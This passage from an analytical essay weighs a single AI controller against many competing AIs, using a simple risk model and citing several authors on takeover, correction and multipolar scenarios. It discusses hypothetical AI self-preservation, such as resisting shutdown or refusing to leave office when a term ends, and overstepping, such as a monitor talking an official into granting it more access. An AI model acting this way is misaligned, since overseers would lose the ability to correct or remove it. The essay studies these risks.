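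Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein rely on comparing people to small states that join coalitions. But small states usually have territory, trade or votes to offer their partners, and people might have little that an unaligned superintelligence wanted. An aligned system would also have to survive among its rivals. If, like Thornley's neutral agents, it would give up nothing to stay in operation, the others could disable it easily. People might therefore want an ally with the selective disposition, one that defended itself against other machines but let its owners switch it off.

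Conflict could also kill people who had enough allies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein concede that if long wars between AIs are likely enough, a one-time gamble on a single AI might be safer. On their 10 per cent figure, with ten independent systems and one ally enough, the gamble would be the better choice if the yearly risk of a fatal war stayed above about 1.9 per cent for a century. If people needed two allies, the threshold would fall to about 1 per cent. If the ten systems were perfectly correlated, any risk of war would make the single AI safer.

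The thought experiment also leaves out correction. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use "AGI" to mean a system that is strategic and seeks power, and they take the chance that a single ruler is safe to be roughly the chance that it is aligned. In the model, *q* is then 90 per cent and *c* is zero. If people had a 61 per cent chance of correcting a bad ruler, one ruler would be as safe as ten independent systems, assuming one ally among the ten is enough. The argument is therefore strong against a controller with a self-preservation drive but much weaker against one that accepts correction.

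### The cases for one and for many

Defenders of a single controller generally expect the dangers of a decentralised world to grow, as two of Goertzel's premises imply. If the yearly risk started at 0.2 per cent and grew by 2 per cent of itself every year, it would reach about 1.4 per cent after a century, and the total risk over that period would be 47 per cent. A controller with a *q* of 30 per cent would then be safer, even if nobody could correct it.

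People might instead learn from accidents and build better defences. If the yearly risk started at 0.2 per cent and fell by 2 per cent of itself each year, the total risk would be only 8 per cent, and a controller would need a 72 per cent chance of correction to match it. Two people who agreed about the drive could therefore still disagree about whether to build a controller if they expected *h* to move in different directions.

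Competition among AIs is one reason to expect the self-preservation drive to strengthen. In *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge describes the worry that AIs which copy themselves very quickly will enter Malthusian competition, in which a population grows until it uses up its resources. The values their makers gave them would then be a handicap, and the survivors would care only about power, resources and reproduction. Turchin and colleagues attribute a related fear to the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagines an economy of market agents that grows by destroying everything people value.

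Even a small handicap could greatly reduce aligned systems' share of the population over time. If they began as a tenth of the population and multiplied 5 per cent more slowly each year than the others, because they spent some of their resources on people, they would make up less than 1 per cent after 50 years. The thought experiment about ten systems leaves out this effect because it describes a single moment.

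Millidge calls the loss of all human values the bad ending for a world with many AIs, and asks whether Malthusian competition leads to it. Competition need not end that way if helping people is itself an advantage. Customers now reward AI systems that serve them well, and governments can ban systems that don't. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* acknowledges that the current environment favours cooperating with people. But it concludes that ruthless strategies would probably win if many equally intelligent agents, drawn at random from all possible designs, had to compete for survival. It offers some hope because developers don't draw agents at random. They explore a narrow range of designs, which makes people less likely to find an ally by luck but also keeps out most of the ruthless designs.

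Wu argues for having many AIs by considering three cases. In the worst case, all the AIs are indifferent or hostile to people. A single ruling AI could then exterminate humanity whenever it liked, but if there were several, the others might block the attempt to keep it from gaining an advantage. In the best case, all the AIs want to help. One might still misunderstand happiness and try to produce it with drugs, but the others could stop it. In the intermediate case, only some AIs support people, and people can join forces with them against the rest.

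The best case is the strongest part of the argument because it does not rely on hostile AIs protecting people by accident. Division has a real benefit here, since other systems can correct one that has gone wrong. But Wu compares outcomes without asking how likely each would be, and assumes that no AI can destroy the others. In the worst case, rivals might block a deliberate extermination and still kill everybody in a war over something else. And if the helpful AIs in the best case had the same training, they might share a mistaken idea of happiness.

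The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* also favours many powers, but more cautiously. It accepts that dangerous technology could spread, that individual AIs might keep attempting takeovers, and that people could become stuck in bad arrangements that nobody can leave on their own. It argues that a single centre has dangers people have examined less, and that many powers might be "the lesser evil".

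Several of those dangers raise *q* or lower *c*. Competition for control of the centre favours ruthless people, which raises the chance of catastrophic goals. A single organisation will probably test its systems less thoroughly than a whole industry would, so deceptive systems are more likely to go unnoticed. Its values may also become permanent. According to the essay, centralised rule has historically gone together with totalitarianism. This evidence is relevant, but it all comes from states that had neighbours, so it may understate or overstate how totalitarian a world government would be.

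Another of its objections is that rival states might attack before a controller exists, to prevent a takeover. Turchin and colleagues similarly warn that even the intention to build an AI that suppresses all others could provoke a pre-emptive nuclear strike. With *q* at 30 per cent and *c* at 80 per cent, a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic war during the transition would cancel the controller's advantage over a decentralised world. The first version of the model omits this risk, so it overstates the controller's safety.

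*Multipolar AI is Underrated* suggests lowering *h* without a central controller, through personal AI assistants that find and negotiate agreements for their owners. Some programs might also read one another's code before making a deal. If two states' systems could each check that the other would keep a promise, the states might cooperate where suspicion now prevents it. This would help only if the code each system showed was the code it used. The essay invites applications to the Foresight Institute, which wants to fund such projects, so it is partly a case for the institute's own programme.

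Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, calls the choice between one superintelligent system and many "a real dilemma". The interactions of many systems would be so hard to predict that nobody could be confident they would help people. A single system would have absolute power over humanity, and that power would tempt people to abuse it. In the model, *h* is therefore very uncertain, and *q* includes human corruption as well as technical failure. Hibbard believes researchers will solve the technical problems and considers the political risks greater.

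Who owns the system affects whom it serves. Hibbard describes a design that gives every person's values equal weight but counts an improvement for more when it goes to somebody who is badly off. A private system might instead weight people by how many shares they own, and in the extreme case it would serve one person. Such a system could carry out its instructions perfectly and still be catastrophic for almost everyone. A self-preservation drive would lead it to protect its owner's rule as well as itself.

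Hibbard's political instincts are somewhat libertarian, but he proposes a collectivist design that would observe everybody closely, because private systems with conflicting aims would compete and safety rules might be hard to enforce on all of them. He also recognises that competing companies and nations might refuse to accept a single system even if it would be better. Rival AIs might instead conclude that cooperation would protect their owners, and negotiate a shared set of goals. That would combine the agents' aims without giving one of them power over the rest, at least at first.

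He also warns that people can correct a bad political decision, but probably not a bad decision in developing AI. This implies a low *c*, which is a reason to favour many systems, or a single one that starts with limited powers, unless *h* is high.

### Arrangements between one and many

People could also build something between a general controller and an ordinary decentralised world. Many such arrangements leave some yearly risk that the controller doesn't cover, so their total risk over *T* years is

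1 − [1 − *q*(1 − *c*)](1 − *h*)ᵀ,

where *h* is now the yearly risk that remains. The table compares five possibilities over a century. Where the assumptions give two values, the first is without the drive and the second with it.

| Arrangement | Assumptions | Risk without the drive | Risk with the drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| General controller | *q* = 30%; *c* = 80% or 10% | 6% | 27% |
| General controller with a 30-year term | *q* = 30%; *c* = 90% or 10%; *h* = 0.2% if it leaves | 16% | 27% |
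| Controller with one narrow task | *q* = 10%; *c* = 90% or 40%; *h* = 0.1% | 10% | 15% |
| Many powers that police one another | *h* = 0.1% or 0.15% | 10% | 14% |
| Many powers without mutual policing | *h* = 0.2% or 0.3% | 18% | 26% |

On these figures, the general controller is the safest choice without the drive and the most dangerous with it, though only slightly more dangerous than many powers without mutual policing. The intermediate arrangements move less in the ranking because they depend less on one machine accepting correction.

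A narrow task might be to block the manufacture of dangerous pathogens. The builders would have fewer goals to specify, which should lower *q*. Governments, courts and armies would still do everything else, so people could remove the machine without losing the institutions they needed to replace it. This should raise *c*. But wars and other dangers outside the task would remain.

These benefits last only while the task stays narrow. A machine that guards against pathogens could reasonably ask to monitor laboratories, then shipments and communications, and self-preservation would give it another reason to ask. If it became a general controller, its risk would rise towards 27 per cent. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* describes a computer security safeguard that might help. The seL4 microkernel, the core of a secure operating system, lets each component use only the resources it has permission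 to use, and mathematicians have proved that this isolation holds. Builders could likewise deny the pathogen monitor any access to weapons or power stations. The proof would apply only to the software, so it would not rule out the monitor persuading an official to grant it more access.

If the controller has a fixed term of 30 years and leaves on time, the ordinary dangers return, and the total risk over the century is 16 per cent. A fixed term is most useful if people spend those 30 years making the world safer. If they halved the yearly risk for the remaining 70 years, the total would fall to about 10 per cent. But a controller with the drive would not leave, so the term limit would not protect people when they most needed it.

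Turchin and colleagues describe designs for an AI Nanny that fall between the simple surveillance network and the full version. One would be a very large system that relied on recorded solutions and data instead of flexible reasoning. Its many opaque modules would make self-improvement difficult, and its size would keep it from escaping onto the internet. Both features should raise *c*. But opaque modules would also hide faults from the people looking for them, so the net effect is uncertain.

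Another possibility is an "AI king", a copy of a human mind that runs on fast hardware and whose main task is to prevent other AIs. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is controversial. A human mind might understand human values better than a newly designed machine, which could lower *q*. It would also probably have a human fear of death, and so a drive to survive for its own sake, which would lower *c*.

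The builders would also have to decide when the machine may act against others. Turchin and colleagues cite Dewey's distinction between a proactive AI, which prevents anyone else from creating one, and a reactive AI, which only limits other AIs once they start to improve rapidly or makes sure they are safe. Rivals would have less reason to attack before a reactive AI is built, so the risk of war during the transition should be lower. But dangerous systems would also have more time to develop, which might raise *h*.

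The fourth arrangement in the table has no controller. Turchin and colleagues call one version of it a "Multipolar Singleton", in which many superhuman AIs with different values negotiate, trade and jointly stop any member from growing without limit. They compare this to the body's immune system, which attacks a cancerous cell before it can take over. A mistake in one member's goals would do less damage than the same mistake in a controller's goals. The group would be a singleton only if its joint decisions were binding.

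For the net to work, its members must all benefit from cooperation, have a peaceful way to settle disputes, and have goals different enough that they don't all share the same mistake. The immune-system comparison also depends on the net as a whole being more intelligent than any rogue member. Turchin and colleagues accept that such a net might collapse into war or into the rule of a single AI. The self-preservation drive could hold the net together if every member feared the others' punishment, or break it up if one member decided that it could be safe only by ruling alone.

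People could also delay the decision. With a yearly risk of 0.2 per cent, waiting ten years would expose them to a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe. If researchers halved *q* to 15 per cent in that time, waiting and then building a controller with the drive would carry a total risk of about 15 per cent over the century, compared with 27 per cent for building it at once and 18 per cent for never building it.

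Waiting is valuable partly because a decentralised world can build a controller later, but people may never be able to get rid of a self-preserving one. If a controller reliably accepted correction, people could try it and change their minds, so they would have less reason to wait. Waiting is also less valuable if nobody uses the time for safety research, or if a rival builds its own controller in the meantime.
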